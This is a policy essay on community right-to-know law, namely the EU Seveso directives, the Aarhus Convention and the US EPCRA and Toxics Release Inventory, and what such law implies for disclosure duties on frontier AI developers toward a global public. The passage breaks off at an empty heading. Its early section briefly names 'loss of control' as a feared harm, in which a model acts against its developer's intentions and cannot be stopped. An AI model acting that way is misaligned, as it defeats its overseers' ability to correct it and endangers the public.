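# Community right-to-know duties and what could replace them for the worldwide public exposed to frontier AI

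## What a right to know is for, and who holds it

A right-to-know duty is a legal duty to give people information about a hazard they are exposed to. The most detailed examples are in European and US chemical-safety law. A factory that stores a toxic gas endangers neighbours who have no dealings with it and cannot see what is inside, so the law requires someone to tell them. More recently, a few governments have written disclosure duties for the companies that train the most capable artificial-intelligence (AI) models, but exposure to those models does not depend on living near a particular site.

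A household near a European plant that stores chlorine should have a safety leaflet. According to *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards*, a discussion paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, these leaflets cover the alarm, the chemicals and what to do in an emergency. When the siren sounds, the family can go indoors and shut the windows. A hospital patient in Kenya, by contrast, might have her operation cancelled because somebody broke into the hospital's network using a model that a company in California had trained and that was good at finding software flaws. She may never have used the model or heard of the company. Nobody would have owed her a leaflet, and it is hard to think of a useful instruction one could have contained.

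Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They learn from enormous quantities of text, code and images, and can then write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company that trains them, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. A safety framework, which California calls a frontier AI framework, is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Developers release a system card with a particular model to report their tests, the risks they found and their safeguards. The card can also serve as the transparency report that California requires.

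The harms people fear most from frontier AI models include cyberattack, biological misuse (someone makes a pathogen with a model's help) and loss of control (a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it). An engineer can estimate how far a chlorine cloud will drift before it thins to a survivable concentration and draw that distance on a map, but these harms have no fixed radius. A stolen password works from any continent, a contagious disease travels with its carriers, and a model outside its developer's control could run on rented computers anywhere. The worldwide public, meaning everyone exposed to a frontier model's possible harms whether or not they use it, therefore includes almost everyone.

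Some AI harms are local, though. A benefits office that screens claims with a faulty model harms claimants in one city, and gas turbines beside a data centre pollute the air that neighbours breathe. For those people, the chemical-plant pattern may fit quite well.

### Three purposes

The most direct use of a right to know is protective action, meaning what people told of a hazard can do to reduce their own exposure, such as sheltering, leaving or patching software. Article 5 of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information that European governments negotiated through the United Nations, requires a public authority that holds information about an imminent threat to immediately pass on whatever could help people prevent or limit the harm (Centre for International Law, *1998 Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*, 1998, an unofficial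 text of the treaty). People can still need protective information after the emergency. The Joint Research Centre gives the example of advice not to eat fruit and vegetables from local gardens after an accident, which may have to stand for days or weeks while laboratories test samples.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the operator. The US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public database of each facility's yearly toxic releases. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) describes the TRI's aim as reducing pollution and lists regulators, environmental groups and communities as its users. The database is meant to make companies cut their releases because other people can see the figures, though it doesn't help a neighbour respond when a tank leaks.

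The remaining purpose is to give people a say in decisions. Under Article 15 of the Seveso III Directive, the European Union's law on major chemical accidents, the public must get an early chance to comment on the siting of a new plant, on significant changes to an existing one, and on new building nearby that could make an accident worse. The authority must consider the comments and then publish the reasons for its decision. The Joint Research Centre also points to Article 12, which lets people comment on the emergency plan for the area outside the plant but does not specify what information they must receive beforehand.

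These purposes require different information, at different times and for different people. A leaflet about the siren doesn't help anyone compare two plants, and a table of annual tonnages doesn't help a resident decide when to shut a window. A draft permit is of little use once the authority has signed it. Protective action depends on informing the people exposed, but a journalist or an insurer in another city can also use information to put pressure on an operator. The Kenyan patient might gain a good deal from disclosures she never reads, if someone else reads them and the company cares how that person responds.

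### When disclosure changes anything

Fung and colleagues mainly set out to examine that proviso. They studied fifteen US disclosure policies and three international ones, including restaurant hygiene grades and corporate financial reports. They use "right-to-know" only for laws that open government records in general, and "targeted transparency" for rules that make an organisation publish specific facts for a specific purpose. The TRI counts as targeted transparency under their definitions, even though Congress created it in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986.

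They model disclosure as an "action cycle". A discloser, usually a company, publishes facts because the law compels it. Users, such as customers, workers or residents, take in the facts, weigh them and change what they do. The discloser notices the change, works out what it means for the business and alters its own conduct. The cycle can break at any of these steps. Even a completed cycle can miss the policy's aim, so they call a policy effective only when the disclosers' responses significantly advance that aim. Their example is a nutrition label that the government hopes will reduce heart disease. If shoppers switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

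Most of the trouble comes at the users' end. People have limited time and get by on rules of thumb, so new facts matter only if they slot into choices that people already make. Fung and colleagues call this embedding, and name three conditions for it:

- **Value.** The information has to help users get something they want. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant.
- **Compatibility.** It has to arrive in a form, and at a time and place, that match the decision. Los Angeles restaurants post a letter grade at the door, where diners are choosing.
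- **Comprehensibility.** Users have to be able to relate it to the choice before them. US employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals at work, and in one study that the authors cite, workers grasped only about 60 percent of the contents.

The data sheets also fail on value. Many workers find it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to use another chemical, so even a sheet they understood perfectly might not change their situation.

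The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 are even closer to the AI case. When officials raised the threat level, they warned the public of a hazard but didn't say how people could protect themselves. Millions of Americans had no idea what to do, and many learned to ignore the alerts.

The cycle fits the pressure purpose best. A siren can succeed without the half of the cycle in which the discloser responds, because a family that shuts its windows is safer at once, even if the plant never changes anything. Where the exposed person cannot protect herself, disclosure helps her only if the discloser changes, which depends on someone whose choices affect the discloser. A paying customer can leave an AI company, but the patient in Kenya buys nothing from it, so she depends on agents, people who act for others. Fung and colleagues allow for agents and think that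 disclosure should suit their routines, but they warn that an agent whose goals differ from those of the people he represents may exaggerate the information for his own ends.

### Who counts as the public

A law that gives people a right to know has to specify who holds it. Usually the test is nearness or jurisdiction, so the right belongs to people who live close to the hazard or within the territory of the government that wrote the law. Both tests are easy to apply because they require only a street address.

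The alternative is to give the right to anyone who could be affected, and nearness is often a proxy for that. The Seveso duty to inform is owed to "all persons likely to be affected by a major accident", and authorities identify them from studies of how far an accident would reach. For a chlorine tank, the two tests identify nearly the same households, so nobody needs to choose between them.

Political philosophers have worked on this choice in a related dispute over who should have a vote. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, starts from the intuition that a person should want a say in decisions that significantly affect her life. Robert Goodin gives the most thorough argument in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A democracy needs an electorate before it can vote on anything, so it needs some principle other than a vote to decide who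 belongs to the electorate. He argues that the principle should be whose interests are affected. Shared territory and shared history matter only where they track those interests, which they often do because people who live together tend to affect one another's interests.

He also rejects the more modest rule that only people bound by a law should help make it. A country's fishing quota binds its own fishermen but also affects everyone else who fishes the same stock.

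If "affected" means actually affected by the decision, the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on which decision wins, and that depends on who votes. Goodin avoids this by counting everyone whom the decision might affect. In its later form, the principle covers everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda".

The obvious objection is that this public has no boundary. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, raised the problem in 1970. As Goodin recounts in his chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), Dahl first called affected interests very likely the best general principle of inclusion available. A few pages later he worried that it had "unlocked Pandora's box", since a Latin American friend had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections. The objection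 is logical as well as practical, because people wanted the principle to distinguish one public from another, and a rule that admits everybody to everything cannot do that.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that the ideal electorate is global, because nearly everyone in the world probably is affected by some possible outcome of nearly every decision. He argues that leaving people out does damage, while including people with no stake does none, because if they vote purely on their interests they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. He concedes that this fails where people without a stake vote in a pattern, as some expatriates may, and that a world electorate may be politically out of reach, and perhaps even undesirable while people's sympathies stay as narrow as they are. His fallback in 2007 was international law that compensates affected outsiders. (Such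 a scheme would itself need disclosure, since nobody can claim for a harm she cannot trace.) A rival answer, in *Defining the demos*, is to leave the vote where it is and limit what a group may do to outsiders, much as a person's freedom stops at injuring others.

This argument becomes stronger in one way and weaker in another when it is applied to information instead of votes. Goodin thinks existing voters resist newcomers partly because each extra voter dilutes everyone else's vote, but an extra reader takes nothing from other readers. In that respect, a worldwide right to know is much easier to defend than a worldwide right to vote, and an unbounded public no longer looks absurd. But Goodin's reply, that including too many people does no harm, does not hold for information. A reader with no stake in a chemical plant may be a saboteur, and a wider audience for details of its hazards is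 more likely to include one. The Joint Research Centre warns that the people most interested in a plant's published safety report may be competitors, industrial spies or cybercriminals on the other side of the world.

### The Aarhus rule against discrimination

The Aarhus Convention already gives people a right to environmental information regardless of where they live. It took effect on 30 October 2001 and has 47 Parties, according to its official United Nations treaty record, *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998). Article 3(9) gives the public access to information, participation in decisions and access to justice "without discrimination as to citizenship, nationality or domicile". Under Article 4, people who request environmental information need not state an interest in it. According to the *Aarhus Implementation Guide*, the negotiators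 thought it necessary to spell out the ban on discrimination, partly because authoritarian rule had left some countries with a habit of discriminating on these grounds, above all in access to information. Some governments were reluctant to accept the principle, which strengthened the resolve of the majority, who considered it non-negotiable.

The Convention's Compliance Committee, which examines complaints that a country has broken the treaty, has had to decide what equal treatment means across a border. EEB's *Case Law of ACCC 2004–2025* (2026), a digest from the European Environmental Bureau, collects its findings. In a Czech case, the Committee asked whether the public concerned in Germany had been given less favourable opportunities to participate than the Czech public. In a case about Hinkley Point C, a British nuclear power station, it considered what Germany owed its own people. It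 concluded that German officials, who knew how strongly their public felt, should at least have asked Britain what it could do to let Germans participate, unless the request had reached them too close to the deadline. At a minimum, they should have passed on links to the British procedure. A foreign public may therefore have a claim on its own government as well as on the state that hosts the hazard.

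Equal access does not require a country to translate every document for everyone its plant might harm. Lithuanians wanted to take part in the permitting of a nuclear plant in Belarus, but the Lithuanian translation of the environmental report was allegedly poor. EEB records that the Committee found no breach of Article 3(9). Full Russian and English versions existed, and in the 2011 census 63 percent of Lithuanians spoke Russian and 30 percent spoke English.

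For AI, the Convention is more useful as a precedent than as a legal tool. Its right of request covers environmental information that public authorities hold, and a model's skill at breaking into computers fits that definition poorly. Authorities may also refuse requests on grounds that include public security and commercial confidentiality, although they must interpret those grounds narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. The United States is also not a Party. The patient in Kenya could ask a Czech ministry for its data on emissions from a Czech chemical works without having to give a reason, but she could not use the Convention against a company in California.

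## Europe: what the Seveso rules tell people near a chemical plant

On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated at the ICMESA chemical works in Meda, north of Milan, and vented a cloud over the neighbouring town of Seveso. The cloud contained dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of the process. A laboratory belonging to the plant's owners found dioxin in samples within days, but the Italian authorities did not learn of it for more than a week. The first families left the worst-contaminated streets sixteen days after the release. By then small animals had died and some children had skin burns.

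With a prompt warning, these people could have left, or at least kept their children indoors and stopped eating from their gardens. European legislators later wrote a series of directives on major chemical accidents, named after the town, which member states must turn into national law. Each new version strengthened neighbours' claim to information.

### From 1982 to 2012

Article 8 of the first Seveso directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982), required governments to make sure that people whom an accident might affect knew the safety measures and "the correct behaviour to adopt". It did not specify who should inform them, how often, or whether they had to ask first. Companies had to tell the authorities far more, including which substances were on site, their rough quantities and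 the conditions under which a major accident could occur. Article 13 allowed the authorities to use that information only for the purpose for which they had requested it. Existing plants had until July 1989, thirteen years after the release at Seveso, to submit the full notification.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 88/610/EEC* (1988) filled most of these gaps. It required that neighbours receive the information "without their having to request it" and that the information be repeated and updated. A new annex listed eleven items it had to cover. The legislators reasoned that people need to know about the hazard as well as the instructions to limit the harm. The duty still applied only to the bigger sites. For example, a separate chlorine store came under some safety duties at 10 tonnes, but its neighbours did not have to be informed until it held 75 tonnes.

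Seveso II, the 1996 directive, required the information to be repeated at least every five years. It also gave the public access to the safety report, in which the operator of a larger site shows that it has identified and controlled its major-accident hazards. Operators could ask to withhold parts of the report for reasons such as commercial confidentiality or public security. A later amendment added schools and hospitals to the places that must receive the information.

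Durling, Gaskarth and colleagues, who worked for the British regulators, point out in *Developing options for providing COMAH site information to the public* that a government could comply with the earlier rules by keeping a paper register that people could visit only in office hours. COMAH is the British name for the Seveso regime. The current law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), or Seveso III, requires information to be permanently available online and covers smaller sites too.

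The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010) says the changes to public information are meant to bring the rules closer to the Aarhus Convention. Swords (2015), in *Seveso III*, gives a more critical history. The EU had ratified the Convention in 2005 and already had a general directive on environmental information. On his account, people near Seveso sites had held most of these rights for years, but governments cited public security, "not entirely correctly", to restrict them.

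### What Article 14 gives a neighbour

Seveso III covers sites that hold dangerous substances above a threshold quantity. Sites above a second, higher threshold are called upper-tier and have stricter duties, and the rest are lower-tier. The EU had 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022, about 43 percent of them upper-tier, according to the European Commission's *Implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). Article 14 and Annex V of the directive set out which information must go to whom.

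| Who gets it | From which sites | What they get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, permanently, including online | All | Operator's name and address; confirmation that the Seveso rules apply and that the operator has filed its papers; what the site does, in simple terms; the relevant dangerous substances and their main dangers; how the warning will come and what to do, or where to find that online; date of the last inspection visit, or where to find it; where to learn more |
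| Anyone, permanently, including online | Upper-tier | In addition: the hazards and their possible effects on health and the environment; the main types of accident and the controls against them; confirmation of the operator's duty to prepare for accidents on site; relevant parts of the emergency plan for the surrounding area; whether an accident could cross a border |
| Everyone likely to be affected, unasked, at least every five years | Upper-tier | All of the above, with "clear and intelligible" information on safety measures and behaviour |
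| Anyone who asks | Upper-tier | The safety report and the inventory of dangerous substances, minus any withheld parts |

The date of the last inspection lets residents check on the inspectors as well as the company, but it may take some effort to find. The Joint Research Centre describes notices on the site fence, printed sheets at the gatehouse and postings on village noticeboards. Some countries run a national website, while others leave online publication to each company, so residents have to know where to look.

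The duty to inform people without being asked applies only to upper-tier Seveso sites. People near lower-tier sites, which make up more than half of Europe's total, have to find the information themselves. *Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024), a Joint Research Centre review of practice in 25 countries, recommends sending them the same information that people near upper-tier sites receive. A site's tier makes little difference to someone in the path of a release, and people who have heard nothing beforehand may not know what to do.

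If an accident at a plant could affect another member state, the host country gives that state's government the information it needs to inform and protect its own residents. A simpler version of this rule has been in the law since 1982. The arrangement works because the receiving government has its own duty to pass the information on. A United Nations convention on industrial accidents, which Swords calls in some respects "a 'Seveso light'", extends this kind of cooperation beyond the EU. A worldwide public could be informed in the same way only if nearly every government took on a duty to pass the information on.

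The safety report has the most detail and also the most exceptions. Under Article 22, a company can ask the authority to withhold parts of the report or the inventory, and the authority can also decide to do so itself. In either case, the grounds must come from the EU's general directive on environmental information, which carries over the Aarhus Convention's grounds for refusal. The company then supplies an amended version, which may be only a non-technical summary but must at least describe the major-accident hazards in general terms, with their potential effects on people and the environment. Article 23 gives people who request information the right to seek a review of how the authority handled their request.

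Swords warns companies that requesting confidentiality does not guarantee it, because the Aarhus public-interest test applies here too. In a case about trials of a plant fungicide, the European Court of Justice held that authorities must apply the test to each individual request, even where national law sets general criteria. Authorities must also release any information they can separate from the sensitive material.

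The company then has to prepare the public version. The Joint Research Centre calls maintaining two versions an onerous task, since some safety reports fill numerous files. If the company edits the public version badly, it may leak sensitive information or cut so much that nobody can follow what is left.

### Britain keeps its safety reports off the registers

Britain replaced this case-by-case weighing with a blanket rule. After Seveso II, its regulators set up public registers for hazardous sites but withheld the safety reports while the government decided what to exclude for security reasons. In November 2001, a few weeks after the attacks on the World Trade Center, the government directed them to keep every safety report off the registers. The direction was still in force when Durling and colleagues described it in 2014.

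A citizen could still request a safety report under the general law on environmental information, but hardly anyone seems to have done so. Swords quotes the Health and Safety Executive, one of the regulators, as saying that officials had redacted two safety reports in eight years. He presumes this means there were two requests.

During the negotiations over Seveso III, the Commission and most member states thought the public's right to know about hazardous sites generally outweighed security concerns. The Commission told Britain that it could not keep the blanket direction after June 2015 but could still withhold particular information case by case. In its 2014 consultation, the Health and Safety Executive announced that the direction would lapse on 1 June 2015. After that, anyone who asked would get the full report unless national security or commercial confidentiality prevented it.

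The direction responded to a reasonable worry that an attacker could use detailed reports to choose a site where a release would hurt many people, or to find a substance worth stealing. But the government's guidance on what to withhold had nine headings, including the substances on site, emergency procedures and the consequences of accident scenarios, and Annex V requires a public summary of some of that material. Durling and colleagues add that withholding facts already public in planning registers and on the internet would achieve little.

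The regulators tried to compromise by writing non-technical summaries, each six to eight pages long, for nine real upper-tier sites. They had trouble describing a chemical's effects on people accurately without being alarmist. Few of the existing safety reports highlighted reassuring facts, such as the gaps between buildings that stop a fire from spreading. Several companies were as worried about their commercial secrets as the government was about terrorists.

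In October 2013, the board overseeing the new British regulations decided that the summaries contained too little to replace a safety report. Anyone who asked would have to be given the report itself, with the sensitive parts removed. This arguably gave the public more than the directive requires, since the directive lists a non-technical summary as an example of an acceptable amended report.

The government also wanted the summaries to use generic labels such as "flammable gases" instead of names like hydrogen. The regulators saw some sense in this, because few residents would know what piperidine is but most understand "toxic". But Annex V allows generic names only for substances that the directive lists by category. Hydrogen has its own entry, so the government would presumably have had to justify the generic label on security grounds.

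### Drawing the zone

Who receives information without asking depends on who estimates how far an accident could reach. Struckl and Wood found only three countries where the authority made this estimate entirely from its own information. In all the others, the company supplied at least part of the analysis, often from its safety report or the scenarios behind the emergency plan. Most countries use the "most conceivable" worst case, an unlikely but plausible catastrophe, rather than the most extreme event imaginable. Households outside the resulting boundary have no right to receive information without asking, even if an extremely unlikely accident could reach them.

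The British project uses an invented site to show how officials turn such an analysis into a zone for leaflets. The nine real summaries contained details that the companies had not agreed to circulate, so the regulators restricted access to them. The regulators instead wrote up a fictional site, the Long Established Chemical Company in Bigtown, and drew two maps of it.

The first is a technical map with three nested zones around the plant, which the regulators use to advise planners on what to build nearby. Its lines follow the calculated hazard, so a line might include the houses on only one side of a road, or half the buildings of a large school. The curved edge of the inner zone also reveals the two places on the site where a major accident could begin.

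The regulators drew the public map by adjusting the boundary of the outer zone to fit the town. They extended it in the west to include whole streets of a housing estate, and pulled it back in the north from the far bank of a river, where there were no properties. The area inside the new boundary is the Public Information Zone, and its residents receive information about the site and what to do in an incident. In 2001, the regulators considered a leaflet adequate if it gave basic instructions and advised people to tune in to local radio for more. By 2014, they thought people might reasonably expect emergency messages on their phones.

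The new outline also hid the two danger points. Residents lose little, because they would go indoors and turn on the radio whichever tank had leaked. A campaigner who wants the company to move a tank or store less in it loses more, and would have to ask for the safety report. In this case, officials could separate the facts people need to protect themselves from those an attacker would want, but some of the hidden facts would also have helped people put pressure on the company.

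### Whether neighbours know what to do

The European Commission reports that in 2022, governments or companies had actively provided safety information around 96 percent of upper-tier sites, up from 91 percent in the previous reporting period and 81 percent in 2012–2014. Neighbours of the remaining sites, roughly 190 in total, had not received it. The Annex V information was permanently available for 96 percent of all sites. This also seems to be an improvement, since the Commission's review for 2015–2018 found that only 17 of 28 member states fully met the duty to keep that information available.

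These figures come from governments reporting on themselves, in answer to narrow questions. The questionnaire in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014) covers whether people near each upper-tier site got safety information during the last five years, who supplied it and how, but not whether anybody read or understood it. The word "actively" may also be too strong. The Commission lists the internet as the most common means of keeping this information available, used by 22 member states, followed by leaflets, used by five. A web page meets the duty of permanent availability, but a resident who has to search for it has hardly received the information unasked.

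Nearly all the countries at the workshop behind Struckl and Wood's report said they do not actively check whether people have read and understood the information. The directive does not require them to collect feedback. Where companies upload their information to a national website, the upload counts as compliance and there is no further inspection. The directive does require the advice for people near upper-tier sites to be "clear and intelligible", but no country described a specific step to check this. Technical experts generally write the text, and Struckl and Wood doubt that the public can follow it. The Joint Research Centre's discussion paper found very few cases where anyone had worked out who the likely readers were and what they needed to know.

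While the first Seveso directive was still in force, the Commission had a study prepared on whether this kind of public communication worked in practice. According to CORDIS's *Public information on major industrial accident hazards*, a notice in the EU's research database, the study also aimed to design a protocol that could become a standard for field-testing such communication. Judging by the 2022 workshop, no such standard came into general use.

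Struckl and Wood report that many people near a hazardous site take no interest in it unless something prompts them, such as a bad smell or a plan for more industry near their home. Homebuyers, investors and councils deciding where to build may also want to know what is nearby. This fits Fung and colleagues' argument that people use information when it bears on a choice they already face. Relying on such choices to create interest works poorly for emergency advice, which people need to remember even when they have no choice to make.

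The advice can also fail during an accident. In Toulouse, the AZF fertiliser factory exploded without warning on 21 September 2001, and the blast broke windows across much of the city. Residents who feared a toxic cloud and wanted to follow the usual advice to shut themselves in often could not, because their windows were broken. In Rouen, a fire began at the Lubrizol chemical works before three in the morning on 26 September 2019. The prefect, the state's senior official in the area, feared that sirens in the night would cause panic and did not sound them until nearly eight, so even households that had memorised the leaflet went five hours without the signal to act on it.

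Serious harm to neighbours is rare, so the leaflets are seldom tested. For 2019–2022, the EU's accident database records 39 deaths inside Seveso sites and one outside, along with 28 injuries outside, although some reports arrive late. The Commission treats the low number of major accidents as evidence that the directive works. It may well be right, but the directive also requires inspections, safety reports and controls on building nearby, so the accident count cannot show what effect the leaflets have.

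Local officials could use emergency exercises to find out what residents remember. Struckl and Wood mention that press coverage of an exercise can draw attention to the advice, and that firefighters can raise it at local events. The directive requires authorities to test the emergency plan for the area around an upper-tier site at least every three years. In 2022, authorities had not tested 21 percent of the existing plans within that time, and governments mostly blamed the pandemic.

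## United States: the 1986 right-to-know law and the evidence on its effects

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *2008 Nationwide Survey of LEPCs* puts the death toll at more than 2,000, and many later estimates are much higher. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, so Americans had reason to ask whether the same thing could happen to them. In August 1985, a cloud of a different pesticide ingredient leaked from the Institute plant, and more than a hundred people went to hospital.

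Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. EPA's *Supporting Statement Part A for Information Collection Request* traces the Act to two chemical accidents in the mid-1980s and gives its aims as encouraging state and local emergency planning and informing the public about nearby chemical hazards. The Act entitles Americans to more information than a Seveso leaflet contains, but they have to request most of it.

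### One tank of chlorine

A factory in a small American town might make household bleach from chlorine and keep up to 20,000 pounds of chlorine on site. *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017), the U.S. Government Publishing Office's text of the Act, sets out what the factory has to report and to whom.

Sections 301 to 303 deal with planning. Each governor appoints a state emergency response commission, which divides the state into districts and appoints a local emergency planning committee (LEPC) for each one. The committee's members must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and the companies themselves. Chlorine is on EPA's list of extremely hazardous substances, so once the factory holds more than 100 pounds, the threshold for chlorine, it has 60 days to notify the commission and the committee. It then names an employee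 to work with the committee and supplies whatever the committee needs to write an emergency plan. The plan has to cover how officials will detect a leak, work out who is in its path, and warn and evacuate the public. The committee must review the plan every year.

If more than a small amount of chlorine escapes beyond the fence, section 304 requires the factory to notify the committee's emergency coordinator and the state commission immediately. It must give the chemical's name, an estimate of the amount, the time and duration of the release, any known health risks, and precautions such as evacuation. But it doesn't have to contact residents, who depend on the coordinator to warn them. The factory later sends a written follow-up, which the public can read.

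Sections 311 and 312 cover the chemicals on site before any accident. The factory gives the committee, the state commission and the fire department a safety data sheet on chlorine. By 1 March each year, it sends them a chemical inventory for the previous calendar year. A basic "tier I" inventory groups chemicals by type of hazard. A "tier II" inventory names each chemical, gives ranges for the largest amount on site during the year and the average daily amount, and states how and where the factory stores it.

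Suppose a resident wants to know what is in the tanks. Under the current section 312 (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Emergency and hazardous chemical inventory forms*), she can write to the committee or the state commission and ask for the factory's tier II information. "Any person" may ask, so she doesn't have to live nearby, and for this much chlorine she doesn't have to give a reason. If the committee doesn't have the information, it must get it from the factory, because the factory held more than 10,000 pounds at some point in the year. For a smaller amount that the committee had no record of, she would have to state a general need, and the committee could decline to ask the factory. She should get an answer within 45 days. The factory can have the tank's location removed from her copy by requesting it.

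She now knows roughly how much chlorine there is, and she can read the emergency plan. But the Act didn't require anyone to send her the inventory unless she asked for it. The committee must have rules for announcing its activities, discussing the emergency plan at public meetings and distributing the plan. It must also publish a yearly notice in local newspapers saying that the documents exist and where to read them. Someone who misses these announcements may never learn that there is anything to request, whereas a household near an upper-tier Seveso site should at least get a leaflet every five years.

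### The Toxics Release Inventory and the power to enforce

Section 313 created the TRI, which covers yearly releases, including those in normal operation. In 1986 it applied to manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees. EPA can add other industries and has done so. The bleach factory has to file if it processes more than 25,000 pounds of chlorine in a year. By 1 July it reports how much chlorine it released into the air, water and land, and how it treated its waste. A senior official certifies that the report is accurate and complete.

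These forms go to EPA and a state official, and the Act requires EPA to put the data in a national database that anyone can reach "by computer telecommunication". The resident doesn't need to write to a committee, or even know that the factory exists, to see the figures, and a reader in Nairobi can look them up too.

Section 322 lets a company withhold only a chemical's specific identity as a trade secret. The company must disclose the general class of chemical instead, and send EPA the real name with its reasons for withholding it. It has to show that it has kept the name confidential, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that a rival couldn't easily work out the name by analysing the product. Anyone can petition EPA to review the claim, and a company that makes a frivolous claim faces a $25,000 penalty.

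The trade-secret exemption doesn't cover the emergency notice under section 304, so a company has to name any chemical that has just leaked. It must also give the name immediately to a doctor or nurse treating an exposed person in an emergency. The public can still find out the health effects of a chemical whose name is secret. This is a more careful compromise than Britain's blanket rule on safety reports, because it lets a company keep a chemical's name from competitors without withholding the information that exposed people need.

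Section 326 lets "any person" sue a company in federal court for failing to submit a data sheet, an inventory, a TRI form or the written follow-up to a release. It doesn't let residents sue over a company's failure to make the first emergency call, although EPA can seek fines and prosecutors can charge anyone who knowingly and wilfully failed to make it. Residents can sue the governor or the state commission if a request for tier II information goes unanswered for 120 days, but the section doesn't let them sue the local committee for failing to write a plan.

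Anyone who wants to sue a company over missing forms must first give it 60 days' notice, which gives it time to file them. In *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), an environmental group had notified a Chicago steel company that its filings were years overdue, and the company promptly submitted them. The Supreme Court held that the group had no standing to sue, because nothing it asked for would remedy the harm the late forms had caused it. The threat of a suit can still get information published, but a company that waits for the notice before filing may risk little from private plaintiffs.

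### What investors and journalists did with the data

EPA published the first TRI figures, covering 1987, in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton studied how journalists and shareholders reacted. His share-price test covered 436 publicly traded companies and used a standard method called an event study. For each company, the researcher estimates how its shares usually move with the market, and then calculates how far they departed from that pattern on the day of the news:

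abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat and β is how strongly it follows the market. Hamilton found that the average abnormal return was negative on the day the data came out, and that the average company lost $4.1 million in market value. Journalists were also more likely to write about a company's pollution if it had reported higher figures.

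An average loss of $4.1 million is small for a large company, and one day's share prices can't show whether any company polluted less afterwards. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, studied the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most when the data came out. These companies later cut their reported emissions by more than others in the same industries.

This is the best evidence in the early studies that the whole action cycle worked, from publication through users' reactions to a change in the discloser's conduct, but it isn't conclusive. Shares presumably fell most where the figures surprised investors, and a company with surprisingly high emissions may have had more cheap ways to reduce them, so it might have cut them even without pressure from shareholders. It's also unclear why investors sold. If they expected fines, lawsuits or stricter regulation, then the pressure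 from the stock market depended on governments and courts being able to impose them. A company that nobody could fine or sue might have had much less to fear from publishing the same numbers.

### What neighbours did with it

Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, compared house prices across ZIP codes in Massachusetts with the releases reported in the TRI. If homebuyers learned from the TRI that an area was more polluted than they had thought, prices there should have fallen, and later cuts in emissions should have raised them. Neither the first publication of the data nor the later reductions had a significant effect on prices.

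This may be because buyers didn't know about the database or already knew about the factories, or because a ZIP code is too large an area to reveal an effect on the nearest streets. In *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values*, Currie, Davis and colleagues (2015) later studied about 1,600 openings and closings of plants that report to the TRI. They found that an opening lowered the value of homes within half a mile by about 11 percent. This is strong evidence that homebuyers mind living near a toxic plant. It doesn't show that they use the TRI, though, because they can see a new factory without it.

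The clearest reactions to the TRI came from investors and journalists, who can work from anywhere. The early evidence that neighbours reacted is much weaker, even though the Act was named for them. This difference matters for a public spread across the world. However, a fall in a company's share price doesn't compensate its neighbours.

### How much of the fall was real

By EPA's count, total releases of the chemicals that companies reported throughout the period fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. This is weaker evidence that publicity works than people often claim, because other factors were also pushing emissions down and some of the reported fall may not reflect real reductions.

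The TRI's effect is hard to separate from other causes because it began across the whole country at once, leaving no comparable group of factories outside it. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and EPA was running a programme that asked companies to make voluntary cuts. Konar and Cohen's comparison within industries helps, since rival companies mostly faced the same rules, but it shows only that some companies cut more than others, not how much of the national decline was due to the TRI.

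The second problem is that Section 313 of the Act lets companies report data they already have, or "reasonable estimates" where they have none, without any extra monitoring. A factory can therefore report lower emissions because it switched to a different formula for estimating leaks from its valves, or less waste because it reclassified an activity. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, found that much of the reduction in reported waste came from companies that had redefined on-site recycling as part of the production process, which they didn't have to report. That finding concerns waste in general, a broader category than releases to the environment, so it doesn't show that redefinition explains as much of the fall in releases.

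De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the emissions factories reported with measurements from EPA's monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always go with similar drops in the measured concentrations. They also tested whether the first digits of the figures followed the pattern that genuine measurements tend to have, in which 1 is much more common than 9. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid fitted the pattern, but the companies' reports on those chemicals didn't. This is a reason to suspect the reports, though estimates rounded in good faith could presumably also disturb the pattern.

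The decline was probably only partly real, and I don't think anyone can confidently estimate the percentage from these studies. They somewhat weaken Konar and Cohen's result, because that study also relied on companies' own reports. Shareholder pressure gives a company a motive to reduce its emissions, but also to choose estimation methods that make them look lower.

### The committees that are supposed to answer

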